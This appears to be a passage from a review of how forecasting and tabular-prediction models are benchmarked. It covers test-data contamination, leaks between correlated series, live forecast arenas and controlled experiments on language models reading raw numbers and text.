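4. Feed the differences and ratios between the suspect and the references into a logistic regression, which returns a probability of contamination.
5. Set the alarm threshold high enough that no clean dataset in a validation set triggers it.

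The references are there because an easy dataset speeds up learning for every model.

Li and colleagues tried this on six models and 137 datasets. They used the developers' documentation to label which datasets were contaminated, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on. By that standard, 19 were contaminated for Chronos and 132 for the first Moirai.

The audit beat the alternatives but was still weak. Its Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.125, compared with 0.044 for the raw error alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of contaminated datasets caught and the share of clean ones cleared, was 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If it raises almost no false alarms, it catches only about one contaminated dataset in five. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since a dataset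 that appears in the training data under another name would be labelled clean. Even so, the audit's result is not enough to justify accepting or rejecting a particular benchmark score.

The same caution applies to the audit's result for TIME, the benchmark built from little-used data. The test raised no alarm for 292 of 300 pairings of a model with a TIME dataset, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that TIME is fresh. But a test that misses most contamination would usually raise no alarm even if the data were contaminated. Li and colleagues also treat TIME as certainly clean because its makers assembled it after the models' release, although some of its series are much older than the models.

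### Leaks between series

The most direct leak occurs when a model is tested on the same series it was trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 models. They found no sign that any team had tested its model on its own training data, but one team's training set was often another team's test set, which helps explain why so few datasets are new to every model.

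Dataset names are a poor guide to which series are the same. The Monash archive's "Elecdemand" is part of its Australian electricity dataset divided by 1,000. Chronos trained on solar output from all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests on solar output from Alabama alone, taken from a different repository and at four intervals that only partly match. TiRex and Toto excluded the solar data as a precaution. Datasets that appear to be the same can also contain different series. Two collections include a ride-hailing dataset from the same source, but one has Uber's series and the other has Lyft's.

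A model can also learn about a test series from a correlated one that covers the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport and road traffic in Madrid in 2024. One model's training data stopped on the same day for every series. A second model was also trained on the later figures for buses, trains and roads, but not for the metro. A metro planner making a real forecast could not have had those later figures. The second model's average error on the later metro figures was 248, compared with 439 for the first model, a reduction of 43%.

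A shared event can connect series that otherwise have less in common. A recession, for instance, affects employment, freight and retail sales at about the same time. Meyer and colleagues tested this with the pandemic. They trained two versions of a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, which were the Dow Jones and indices from outside the United States. These indices ended in 2019 for one version and ran to the end of 2020 for the other. Both versions forecast the American S&P 500 index for 2020, which was in neither training set.

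Up to 1 May, the version trained on the crash in the other indices had an average error of 190 points, against 217 for the other version. After 1 May the two were equal. Fewer than 1% of the training observations came from the affected indices, so a small overlap can matter, but the effect varied between training runs. The version trained on the crash did better in eight of ten, with results ranging from 37% better to 5% worse. The size of the effect in a full-scale forecasting model is unknown.

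An audit such as TSFMAudit isn't designed to catch leaks through correlated series or shared events, in which the test series itself never appears in the training data. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose that developers be free to train on any existing data, and that benchmarks score forecasts only for dates after the last one in any competing model's training set.

### Registering forecasts before the outcome

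Meyer's group at Paderborn University then went further and built a live platform. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes daily rounds on 186 series of electricity consumption, generation and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States. In one round, submissions for German electricity consumption open at 08:00 UTC. Every participant receives the last 1,000 quarter-hourly readings and has until 08:14 to submit a forecast for the next day, after which the platform rejects submissions. Once that day is over, the platform computes each model's MASE and updates the Elo ratings.

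This prevents all the leaks described above, because neither the test values nor any correlated values from the same period exist when the window closes.

The ratings in *TS-Arena* come from a replay of 2025, not from live rounds. Each pretrained model entered the replay only from its public release date, so it still faced values newer than itself. The replay had more than 5,000 rounds:

| Model | Rounds | Elo | MASE |
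|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2 | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |
| VisionTS++ (base) | 2,422 | 862 | 1.026 |

Eighteen of the 20 pretrained models rated above the seasonal naive forecast, and Chronos-2's rating lead over that forecast corresponds to winning 89% of rounds. Memorised test values therefore can't be the main reason these models beat simple methods. The replay included no ARIMA or boosted trees, so it provides less evidence about their lead over stronger baselines.

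The order at the top is uncertain because the Elo ratings have margins of roughly 70 to 100 points either way. Those margins come from replaying the same rounds in 500 shuffled orders, so they don't reflect how much results might differ in another year. The average MASE scores are also hard to compare, because Chronos-2 joined in mid-October and TiRex at the end of May, so their averages cover different seasons. *TS-Arena* attributes TiRex's lower error to steadier forecasts, but the difference in dates could explain it equally well. Elo avoids this problem by comparing two models only on rounds that both entered.

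Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LiveHouse-TS*, a broader live test with 17 continuously updated datasets from 11 domains, including river flow, shared bicycles, cryptocurrency prices and earthquakes. They report that pretrained models still forecast well on real future data, but rank very differently than they do on archived benchmarks. Leakage could cause such a change, but so could the new mix of datasets, because the leading models score close together and TIME's ranking shifts when only the weighting of its tasks changes.

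### Dating tasks against a model's training

An easier approach is to keep using archived tasks but test a model only on those dated after its knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the TimesX benchmark this way in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*. It has 190 series of Google searches, commodity prices and exchange rates, each with text about related events.

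The text needs to be dated as carefully as the numbers, because a report written after the forecast date could reveal the outcome. An agent that searches the web during a test can easily find such a report. In TimesX, one language model proposes events that might explain a series, a second checks them against web pages, and a third adds details using searches limited by date. This costs about $0.70 per series for each three months of data, or $133 for the whole benchmark, so the benchmark is affordable to refresh.

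Liu and colleagues compared errors on 120 search series before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They ran two forecasting models on the same series as a control:

| Model | MASE before | MASE after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
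| Moirai 2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

The later period was hardly more difficult for the forecasting models, so most of the language models' extra error probably arises because their training data covered only the earlier period. Gemini was more accurate than TimesFM before the cutoff but less accurate afterwards. It could have gained its earlier advantage without memorising any search figures, since a model trained on text that gives an election's date can infer when searches for the candidates peaked. This doesn't help with next year's election, whose outcome isn't in any training data.

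Fewer dated tasks remain usable as new models come out with later training cutoffs. A model with a cutoff in mid-2026 could be tested on only the last few months of a benchmark that runs to the end of that year. The method also relies on developers to publish a correct cutoff, and some publish none. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, found no cutoff for Mistral's Timestral models and used their release date instead, which is safer but leaves less test data.

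### New dates from a familiar source

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, argue that recent dates don't make a test fully independent of training. They started every forecast on 1 January 2026 and compared six pretrained models with seven other methods. The data covered Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates, and formed seven groups because the Wikipedia data was split into daily, weekly and monthly views.

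Pretrained models came first in five groups. On exchange rates, the test detected no difference between any of the 13 methods, including the seasonal naive forecast. On electricity, a classical method called Theta came first, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. The electricity result covers only 46 series over 48 hours, starting on New Year's Day, so it is weak evidence about electricity forecasting in general.

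The biggest gains were on Wikipedia, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% below that of the best classical method on weekly views and 26% below on daily views. The reduction was about 12.5% on weather and air quality. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series explained these differences, but neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the amount of irregularity matched the size of the gains.

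Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 make up most of TimesFM's original training collection, around 100 billion values. If training on this data helps, TimesFM should have a larger advantage over other pretrained models on Wikipedia series than on others. The six pretrained models were ranked on every series. On average, the two TimesFM versions placed 0.53 ranks above the three Chronos versions on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 above them on the 754 others.

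The difference is statistically clear but small. The rank-biserial correlation is −0.13, which means that if one Wikipedia series and one other series are picked at random, TimesFM's advantage is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56 or 57 times in 100. The very low p-value (below 0.00001) probably overstates the certainty, because page views on one website over the same dates tend to move together.

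Comparing models on the same series controls for how difficult the series are, but not for how well each model's design suits them. TimesFM might handle sudden bursts of traffic better than Chronos. However, TimesFM 3.0 barely outranked Chronos-2 on the air-quality series, which are also spiky, and this counts somewhat against that explanation. The argument for memorisation also assumes that Chronos saw much less Wikipedia traffic data in training than TimesFM did.

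Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six models came out before 2026. *TS-Arena*'s list from April 2026 includes TimesFM 2.5 but not TimesFM 3.0, so the release date of 3.0 is worth checking. But TimesFM 2.5 was nearly as far ahead of Chronos-2 as 3.0 was on daily and weekly page views.

Whether this familiarity is a flaw depends on the user. Someone who forecasts web traffic will keep benefiting from it, because next year's page views will probably behave like those in the training data. A hospital does not benefit, and a leaderboard full of web traffic would lead it to expect too much of the model on its own data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks should hold out whole domains as well as dates, but this is possible only if developers disclose what data they trained their models on.

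The test also showed a weakness that doesn't appear in accuracy rankings. An 80% range should contain the outcome 80% of the time, but every pretrained model's ranges contained it less often than that on average. Moirai 2's contained it only 71% of the time, compared with 89% for Theta's. A shop that used the pretrained models' ranges to set its stock would run out more often than planned.

### The price of live and hidden tests

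Live tests take a long time to give a clear answer. Nicolaysen compared three pretrained models, Chronos-2 and two Timestral models, with seasonal ARIMA and boosted trees at forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic price zones. On 361 daily forecasts from 2025, the pretrained models' average error was 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower. On the 14 days available after Timestral's release, the gap was almost the same, at 0.73 to 1.33 points.

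But Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that a 14-day test could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and so recorded the newer result as undetermined. The smallest detectable difference usually shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so confirming a one-point lead would take about four months. By then, the makers of the leading models may well have released new versions. Waiting is impractical for slower series such as annual GDP, which is included in LiveHouse-TS and provides only one new value a year.

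A live round also can't be repeated. A model released in December can't enter October's rounds, and a researcher who changes one setting has to wait for new data to see the effect. TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive* partly solves this by publishing past inputs, outcomes and registered forecasts every quarter. Researchers can test a new model on this data immediately, but the results don't count towards the official rankings, and later models may be trained on the archive.

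Live tests cover few domains because they need a source that publishes continuously, and hospitals and shops rarely publish their records as they make them. TS-Arena uses only electricity data and leaves out generation from coal and gas, whose series are mostly flat with occasional spikes. Impermanent, another live benchmark that Nicolaysen describes, uses only activity on the software site GitHub. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that openly published data is also the most likely to end up in training collections, so live tests may favour familiar domains.

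Hidden tests avoid the wait for future data, because the organisers keep an archive private and can run any model on it at any time. The archive can include medical or customer records that they could never publish. Even requiring registration may help. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the rows of a credit dataset that required it, although the model could give the column names.

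However, keeping test data secret doesn't solve the problem of correlated series or shared events. A private record of hospital admissions in 2020 still reflects the pandemic, which appears in other data used to train every recent model. Outsiders also can't check hidden data for the duplicates and bad splits that TabArena's reviewers found in public tables, or study individual errors to improve their methods. Çelik and Purucker worry about secret test data for tables because it prevents this study of errors.

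LePage and Hultgren (2026) combine the approaches in *FUTURE-TS Empirical Benchmarking*, using public tasks for development, a hidden archive for quick comparisons and live tasks as a check on both. Their benchmark is small, with 15 tasks and 2,382 values to forecast. They work for TSFM.ai, a company that hosts forecasting models.

Firms have an advantage here because their own future data are private and new. A shop can save several models' forecasts every Friday and score them a week later. Before a quarter begins, it can also use its customer table to record each model's predictions of who will leave during the quarter, then score them when the quarter ends.

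## Controlled experiments on language models given raw numbers

A language model may predict badly because the table has too many columns, because its numbers split into awkward tokens, or because the outcomes are close to random. A poor score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but researchers can separate them by changing one property of the data at a time and checking whether accuracy changes. In the experiments below, the model reads the data in a prompt and answers without running code. Few people would use a current model that way for serious work, but the restriction lets researchers measure what the model can do with numbers by itself.

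### Opus 4.6 on 19 small tables

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran a long series of such tests on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Each prompt contained three CSV files: the training rows, their labels, and the test rows. The column headings were plain numbers, so the model couldn't use its knowledge of what high blood pressure or a missed payment usually leads to. It could write out some reasoning before its predictions, but each request had a one-minute time limit.

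They began with 19 classification datasets, of which 17 were classic teaching datasets and two were artificial. They split each dataset in 25 different ways, each time using 80% of the rows as labelled examples. They also ran eight classical methods on the same splits. Three were versions of nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the most common label among the 1, 5 or 10 most similar rows. The others were logistic regression, a random forest, two kinds of boosting, and a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar rows tend to share a label.

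To compare results across datasets, Garnelo and Czarnecki rescaled accuracy so that always choosing the most common class scores 0 and the best classical method scores 1. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.42 on the 11 datasets they kept, with 64% of its labels correct. It learned something from the examples, but much less than methods that are decades old.

### A probe for memorised tables

Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded the other eight datasets after two checks, one of them for memorisation. In the memorisation check, they removed every row of one class from the labelled examples, then asked for labels on rows of that class. A method that learns only from the prompt has never seen the missing label and should score zero, as all eight classical methods did. Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for breast cancer and irises, and to a large extent for wines and banknotes.

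This probe can raise false alarms. The prompt stated that labels are whole numbers starting from 0 and mentioned classes 0 and 1. A model that sees only 0s in the examples could therefore guess that an unfamiliar-looking row belongs to class 1, without remembering anything. If it sees only 0s and 2s, it could guess the missing label 1 just as easily. The classes in all four flagged datasets are easy to tell apart, so rows of a missing class would stand out.

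Memorisation is still likely for the iris and wine datasets, because Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete rows from both. But a false alarm from the probe removes a dataset on which the model may have predicted well without memorisation, so the results on the remaining datasets may somewhat understate how well Opus 4.6 predicts.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also dropped four datasets on which no classical method beat guessing. One of them consists of finished tic-tac-toe boards, which is odd because the board determines who won. They may have encoded the boards incorrectly. The remaining 11 datasets have 150 to 690 rows and 4 to 60 columns.

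### Five explanations for the failure

Practitioners have offered several reasons why language models predict badly from tables, and Garnelo and Czarnecki devised a test for each of five.

To test whether overlapping classes were the problem, the experiment moved all rows of one class in five steps, from a position where two classes shared the same centre to one with a clean gap between them. Every classical method succeeded once the gap opened, but Opus 4.6 barely improved. Even with the classes fully separated, its accuracy was only 40% of the way from guessing to perfect.

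The CSV format was another possible cause of the model's errors, since it scatters each column's values across many lines. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the answer to the table as an extra column, in both training and test rows. The model had to find the column that matched the labels, among as many as 60 others, and copy it. It scored at or near the maximum at most table widths. The small models that Ma and colleagues tested had lost track of columns in wide tables, so the ability to keep track of them probably depends on the model.

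Long decimals can take up many tokens, which might make numbers hard to compare. Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to Opus 4.6 or to any classical method.

The model also had to label a whole test set in one answer, so it might have reasoned too little about each row. Splitting the same rows across two or four separate prompts left the score almost unchanged, at 0.41 in both cases. But even the smallest batches had about seven rows, so the experiment didn't test how the model would score if it reasoned at length about one row at a time.

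The remaining factor was the number of columns. Because wide datasets differ from narrow ones in many other ways, Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns using random projection, which builds new columns by adding up the old ones with random weights. For example, the shop's customer 101 made 2 orders and 1 complaint. One new column might be 0.3 × orders + 0.9 × complaints, which gives 1.5, and another 0.8 × orders + 0.1 × complaints, which gives 1.7. Software can make 4 or 64 such columns from the same two facts. The table gets wider but contains no new information, and any two of the new columns are normally enough to recover the original pair.

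They projected the 11 datasets to widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to each dataset's original number of columns. All eight classical methods stayed level or improved as the width increased, because a wider projection keeps more of the original information. Opus 4.6's rescaled score fell by about 0.009 per added column. At that rate, going from 4 columns to 60 would lower its score by half the distance between guessing and the best classical method. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better than guessing on most datasets.

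A second, cleaner version of the test starts from 20 artificial two-column tasks, such as telling apart two spirals of points, and expands them to as many as 64 columns without changing the information they contain. The classical methods again held steady or improved, while the language model's accuracy fell quickly.

This is strong evidence that width itself hurts Opus 4.6 in this mode. The width at which it fails on ordinary tables is less certain, because random projection spreads the useful information over every column. In a real table, two or three columns often contain most of that information, and a model that can find a matching column among 60 might also find those.

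### What the predictions resemble

Garnelo and Czarnecki then compared Opus 4.6's predictions with those of 252 versions of classical methods, to see whether the model was imitating one of them. For each two-column task, they gave it 60 labelled points and asked it to label 400 more on a grid. A Gaussian process agreed with the model on 91.6% of the grid, and copying the label of the nearest given point matched it on 91.0%. With two columns, Opus 4.6 therefore seems to label points much like their neighbours.

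On the 11 wider datasets, no classical method agreed with the model on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki considered whether the model might be following a classical method but guessing more often as the number of columns increased. They replaced some of each method's predictions with the most common class, with more replacements on wider tables, and tuned the amount to maximise agreement with the model. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, and they concluded that noise on top of a classical method doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

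That conclusion is too strong, because the test could hardly have detected guessing. Suppose a model copies the nearest row's label half the time and flips a coin otherwise, on a table with two equally common classes. The plain nearest-neighbour method would agree with the model on 75% of rows. Replacing half of the method's predictions with coin flips would reduce the agreement to 62.5%, because its flips would be independent of the model's. Replacing them with one fixed class would also give 62.5%. Adding guesses to the method can therefore lower its agreement with a model even when the model does guess.

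The two agreement figures also come from different procedures. For the two-column tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over ten runs, which removes much of the randomness. For the wider datasets, they used one answer per split. Repeating each question on those datasets would show how often the model gives the same answer, and so how much of the disagreement is due to chance. They leave open the possibility that the failure is a structured form of guessing.

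The model's explanation of its method isn't conclusive evidence of how it made its predictions. In a separate test on the two-column tasks, the model had to give predictions and write its rule as a formula. Both fitted the data in 6 of the 20 tasks, only the predictions fitted in 4, and neither fitted in 10. A data analyst who asks a language model to explain a prediction may get a rule that the model didn't follow.

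### How far one model's results reach

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a second model, Qwen3-235B, only on the two-column tasks, and it also behaved most like methods based on distance. The finding that accuracy falls as tables get wider comes from Opus 4.6 alone, which was tested in a single pass with a one-minute limit and no column names. Newer models may do better, especially if they can reason for longer. The prompts for all the experiments cost about $940, so it would be affordable to repeat them on several current models.

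The two researchers also wrote the paper on Nexus, a tabular foundation model, so they benefit if language models prove unsuitable. But they publish the exact prompt and settings, so someone with the opposite interest can easily check their work.

The test of three Google Gemini models in *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) is hard to interpret. The task was to predict which products launched on the website Product Hunt would be followed within 18 months by a Series A round, an early investment from venture capital firms. Fewer than 1% of the products were. The models received figures such as votes and rankings, but no product names, descriptions or labelled examples. The score was average precision, which is high when the true cases rank near the top and would be about 0.008 for a random order.

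Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.034, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three, came last with 0.023. Logistic regression, trained on about 47,000 launches, scored 0.044, but other figures in the paper imply that it scored about 0.024 on the hidden test set, so the 0.044 probably comes from a different part of the data. If the Gemini scores come from the hidden set, Gemini 3 Flash did better than logistic regression. The safer conclusion is that a language model can rank launches several times better than chance without labelled examples, presumably because its training data included information about start-ups.

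### Column names and a handful of labelled rows

That kind of background knowledge is the main reason to expect language models to do well on small tables. With the shop's five labelled customers, boosted trees have almost nothing to learn from, but a language model has already learned that people who complain and rarely order are likely to leave. With 5,000 customers, boosted trees can learn the pattern in more detail than general knowledge could provide, so the language model's advantage should disappear.

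Çelik and Purucker put the limit at about 64 labelled rows and describe tests in this range as the best evaluations of language models on tables. An early example is TabLLM (Hegselmann and colleagues, 2023). Ihlamur and colleagues say it beat boosted trees on medical tables when the column names were informative. Garnelo and Czarnecki point out that TabLLM adjusts the language model's weights for the task, so its results don't show what a prompt alone can achieve.

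When Bordt and colleagues removed the column names from a new income table and rescaled its numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 20 points. This is more direct evidence that much of what looked like learning from the rows was knowledge the model already had about income.

Relying on names also makes predictions fragile. In *Robustness is Important* (2025), Liu, Yang and Adomavicius changed details of the data that should not affect the prediction, such as variable names. Renaming the variables alone could change the size of the prediction error by as much as 82%. They found this both with prompting and after training on the task. A bank using such a model could get different credit decisions from the same records after renaming a database column.

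*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, by Gorla and Puduppully, casts doubt on one of the best-known claims about small tables, which concerns the open model Tabula-8B. Its developers trained Llama 3 8B on about four million tables written out as text, and reported that the resulting model was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN when all three had only a few labelled rows.

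Gorla and Puduppully ran Tabula-8B on 165 datasets with four labelled rows in each prompt. It was right 63.4% of the time on average, while always naming the commonest class would have been right 48.7% of the time. Most of that lead came from one kind of question:

| What the model predicts | Datasets | Median gain over the commonest class |
|---|---|---|
| One of two classes | 64 | 2.5 points |
| One of several classes | 55 | −0.3 points |
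| Which quarter of the values a number falls in | 46 | 32.6 points |

Many of the best results in the last row came from predicting the closing prices of shares and bitcoin. The input columns included the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost the same number, so this was target leakage. Tabula-8B's training data also contained many of the answers, including all 753 labelled test rows of a table on women's employment. Eight of the ten datasets on which it did best had some form of contamination.

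The study's most useful control was a version of Llama 3 8B trained on 50,000 general instructions and no tables. It was right 58.6% of the time on the two kinds of class prediction, compared with 63.5% for Tabula-8B and 47.7% for the original model. Most of Tabula-8B's improvement therefore seems to come from learning to follow the prompt. After the control was also given examples of the quartile format, it did as well as Tabula-8B on datasets without share prices.

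The most-common-class baseline is demanding here because Gorla and Puduppully took the most common class from the test set, and four labelled rows aren't enough to identify that class reliably. They also didn't rerun XGBoost or TabPFN, so Tabula-8B may still beat both with four rows, even if none of the three is very useful.

Sakhno et al. (2026) report results on bank-style transaction data that fit this reading. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, both scored low whether given 0, 4 or 16 labelled examples. TabPFN and CatBoost scored much higher, but only with the full set of labels. These results don't show which method is best with 16 examples, so they don't contradict the claim about 64 rows. They do mean that a firm with 16 labelled cases may do better to collect more labels than to look for a better model.

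### Language models as forecasters of series

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver and colleagues made the equivalent claim for time series, reporting that GPT-3 and Llama 2 forecast about as well as models trained for the purpose, and sometimes better. They wrote each series as text, digit by digit, and had the model continue it many times to produce a set of possible futures. The middle value at each step is the forecast, and the spread gives a range.

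The result surprised people because nobody had trained these models to forecast. Gruver and colleagues attributed it partly to the models' bias toward simple, repeating patterns, which suits a series with a weekly cycle. They also found that GPT-4 could do worse than the older GPT-3, in part because of how it splits numbers into tokens. A more capable language model wasn't necessarily a better predictor, as was also the case with the Gemini models on Product Hunt launches.

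Other researchers then built language models into larger forecasting systems, in which a small trained layer converts the series into the language model's internal format and another converts the model's output into a forecast. Several of these systems set records on the long-horizon datasets of the time. Tan and colleagues (2024) asked in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* whether the language model contributed to these results.

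Researchers tested three forecasting systems built on language models by making ablations, which are copies with one part removed or replaced. One copy had no language model, and two others replaced it with a single small network layer or block. They trained each copy on the same data and compared its forecasts with those of the complete system. Accuracy didn't fall, and in most cases it improved, with a small fraction of the computation. Giving the language model random starting weights instead of pretrained ones didn't reduce accuracy either, so its knowledge of text wasn't helping.

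This finding counts against the systems Tan and colleagues tested, but it doesn't refute Gruver's, because a prompted model has no trained layers around it that could do the forecasting instead. Tan and colleagues showed that a system's good score is evidence for the language model inside it only if someone has also tested the system without that model. Xu and colleagues cite an ablation with this result and judge that current evidence doesn't show that language models extend number sequences more accurately than specialised models.

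Later work on prompted models has mostly confirmed that they are fragile. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* describes a remedy that adds a little random noise to the history before converting it to text, gets forecasts for several noisy versions, and takes the median. The amount of noise is proportional to how much the series varies. The paper reports consistent improvements, including on two new datasets that were not in the training data of any model used.

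Noise contains no information about the future, so a good forecaster shouldn't need it. The gain suggests that the models respond to accidental features of the digits, and that averaging over altered copies cancels out their effect. The paper's mathematical argument for the improvement doesn't prove that the error gets smaller. Its central inequality compares signed differences between forecast and target, so a forecast that is far too low would satisfy it.

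The best specialised models also do better than language models in direct comparisons, both on the TimesX search series from after the language models' knowledge cutoff and in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*. There is therefore little reason to give a chat model a long series of plain numbers when free forecasting models will do better in under a second.

### When the text carries the information

All these experiments on raw numbers leave out what language models do best, which is using information in text. Suppose the council announces that it will close the shop's street next Saturday. A forecast based on two weeks of sales would be about 57 items, and no model that sees only sales can do better. A language model that reads the announcement might forecast 20. Xu and colleagues make the general point that policy announcements, company filings and outbreak reports can change an outlook before any effect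 appears in the numbers.

*Context is Key*, by Williams and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of this ability. Each of its 71 forecasting tasks, drawn from seven domains, pairs a time series with text needed for a good forecast. In one task, the text describes a heat wave that will raise electricity use to four times its normal level for a few hours. The score gives extra weight to the period the text is about and penalises forecasts that break a limit stated in the text. Giving a large language model the history and the text in a plain prompt worked best, beating both statistical methods and time-series foundation models, although the language models also made some very large errors.

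A model can score well on such a task without needing the text if the series is easy to forecast from its history. The basic control is to run the same model with and without the text. If the shop sells 15 items on the Saturday of the closure, and the model forecasts 56 without the announcement and 20 with it, the error falls from 41 to 5. If a specialised model also misses badly, that confirms that the history didn't contain the answer.

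Another useful control is to replace the announcement with one that shouldn't affect the forecast, such as news that the shop has repainted its sign. If the forecast changes just as much, the model is reacting to the presence of text rather than its meaning.

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) ran a version of this last control, with worrying results. The study used invented earnings announcements and independently varied whether the share price had been rising, whether earnings beat expectations, and whether the commentary, which contained no information, sounded cheerful or gloomy. Six small language models each answered 2,016 prompts about where the share price would go.

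In five of the six models, changing the tone shifted the answer more than changing the earnings result did. Recent price movement also outweighed earnings in five. In a separate test, the models identified the numerical facts correctly between 51.0% and 95.8% of the time, so some may have ignored the earnings because they misread them. The largest model had fewer than eight billion parameters, and all had to answer without reasoning first. Bigger models may be less swayed by empty commentary, but anyone who feeds news to a forecasting model should test for this effect.

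Real text is also noisier than the text in a designed test. The heat-wave note gives the size and timing of the effect, which is almost enough to determine the answer, but a company's annual report is rarely that specific. *Grounding Long Financial Text with Semantically-Enriched Tables via Multimodal Learning* (2026) predicts earnings from financial tables and management's written discussion. Simply joining a numerical summary of the text to one of the table gave worse predictions than using the table alone. The text helped only in a design that used the table to decide which parts of the text to use. The models were trained networks, not prompted language models, but the result shows that adding relevant text can make predictions worse.

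Results from start-up investing are more encouraging. Ihlamur and colleagues describe VCBench, an earlier benchmark in which language models read 9,000 anonymised profiles of company founders and pick those likely to succeed. DeepSeek-V3's picks were right six times as often as the market average, compared with 1.7 times for the start-up programme Y Combinator and 2.9 times for leading investment firms. Founder profiles include details that a table of numbers would lose, such as where someone worked and what they built there. The comparison with the Gemini models on Product Hunt figures isn't controlled, because the two benchmarks test predictions of different outcomes.

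Specialised models are weak on free text. Google's TabFM, for example, was trained only on numbers and categories, and *TabFM* (2026) states that the model encodes free text without representing what the words mean. Language models are therefore more likely to have an advantage on a table with a column of doctors' notes than on a table of laboratory values.

Even when a forecast depends on information in text, a language model doesn't have to produce it. A shop owner could enter a street closure as a covariate, a column with 1 for closed days and 0 for the rest, and give it to a specialised forecasting model such as Chronos-2. This works if the model's input data includes earlier closures. If the street has never closed before, someone has to estimate the effect from general knowledge. The strongest evidence for language models would be more accurate forecasts than those of specialised models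 given the same facts as covariates, in tests on real announcements published after the models' training ended.

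## Questions about data, answered with and without code

Most people who ask a language model about a data file now use one that can run code. Such a model doesn't have to write out long sums as text, but it still has to choose what to compute and interpret the result. Researchers can measure how much code helps by asking one model the same questions and changing only its access to the data.

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare how models answer with and without code. In the direct setup, the prompt contained the numbers and the model could only reason about them. In the code-only setup, the prompt left the numbers out. The model wrote Python to query the series, read the output, and repeated this until it was ready to answer. A third setup combined the two. The paper tested two open models, OpenAI's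 gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b.

### How TimeSeriesExam and TSFU work

Their main test was TimeSeriesExam, which has 746 questions. Cai, Choudhry and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced it in *TimeSeriesExam* (2024), but Rechtorík and colleagues wrongly credit it to Merrill and colleagues, who made a different benchmark.

The questions come from 104 templates. One is about whether a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The software first picks which option will be correct, then generates an artificial series to match it. Other templates cover trends, anomalies, comparisons of two series, and Granger causality, where past values of one series help predict another.

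Cai and colleagues then made the exam harder. They had several models take it and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b and discrimination a for each question, using this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They dropped the questions with the lowest a + b and generated new ones from the same templates. This selection partly explains the low scores of models from that period. The formula also doesn't account for guessing. A very weak model's predicted chance of success can fall to zero, even though random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time.

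The other test, TSFU (Fons and colleagues, 2024), has 2,000 questions about artificial series, 200 for each of ten features such as seasonality and volatility. In the original, a model first answers whether a feature is present and then identifies its type. Rechtorík and colleagues merged the two steps by adding an option for "none of these".

### Scores and token costs

| Test and model | Direct | Code only | Both | Guessing |
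|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, qwen3-next-80b | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Models scored highest every time when they had both the numbers and code. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt qwen3-next-80b, which was weaker at coding. The best scores look less impressive when compared with guessing, because 78.0% is 63% of the way from the guessing rate to a perfect score, and 65.6% is 51%.

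gpt-oss-120b also wrote fewer tokens when it could use code. On TimeSeriesExam, the model averaged 13,340 tokens per question in the direct setup, 4,036 with code only and 4,693 with both. These figures exclude the input, which is longer when the prompt contains the series. The other model wrote 12,000 to 17,000 tokens in every setup.

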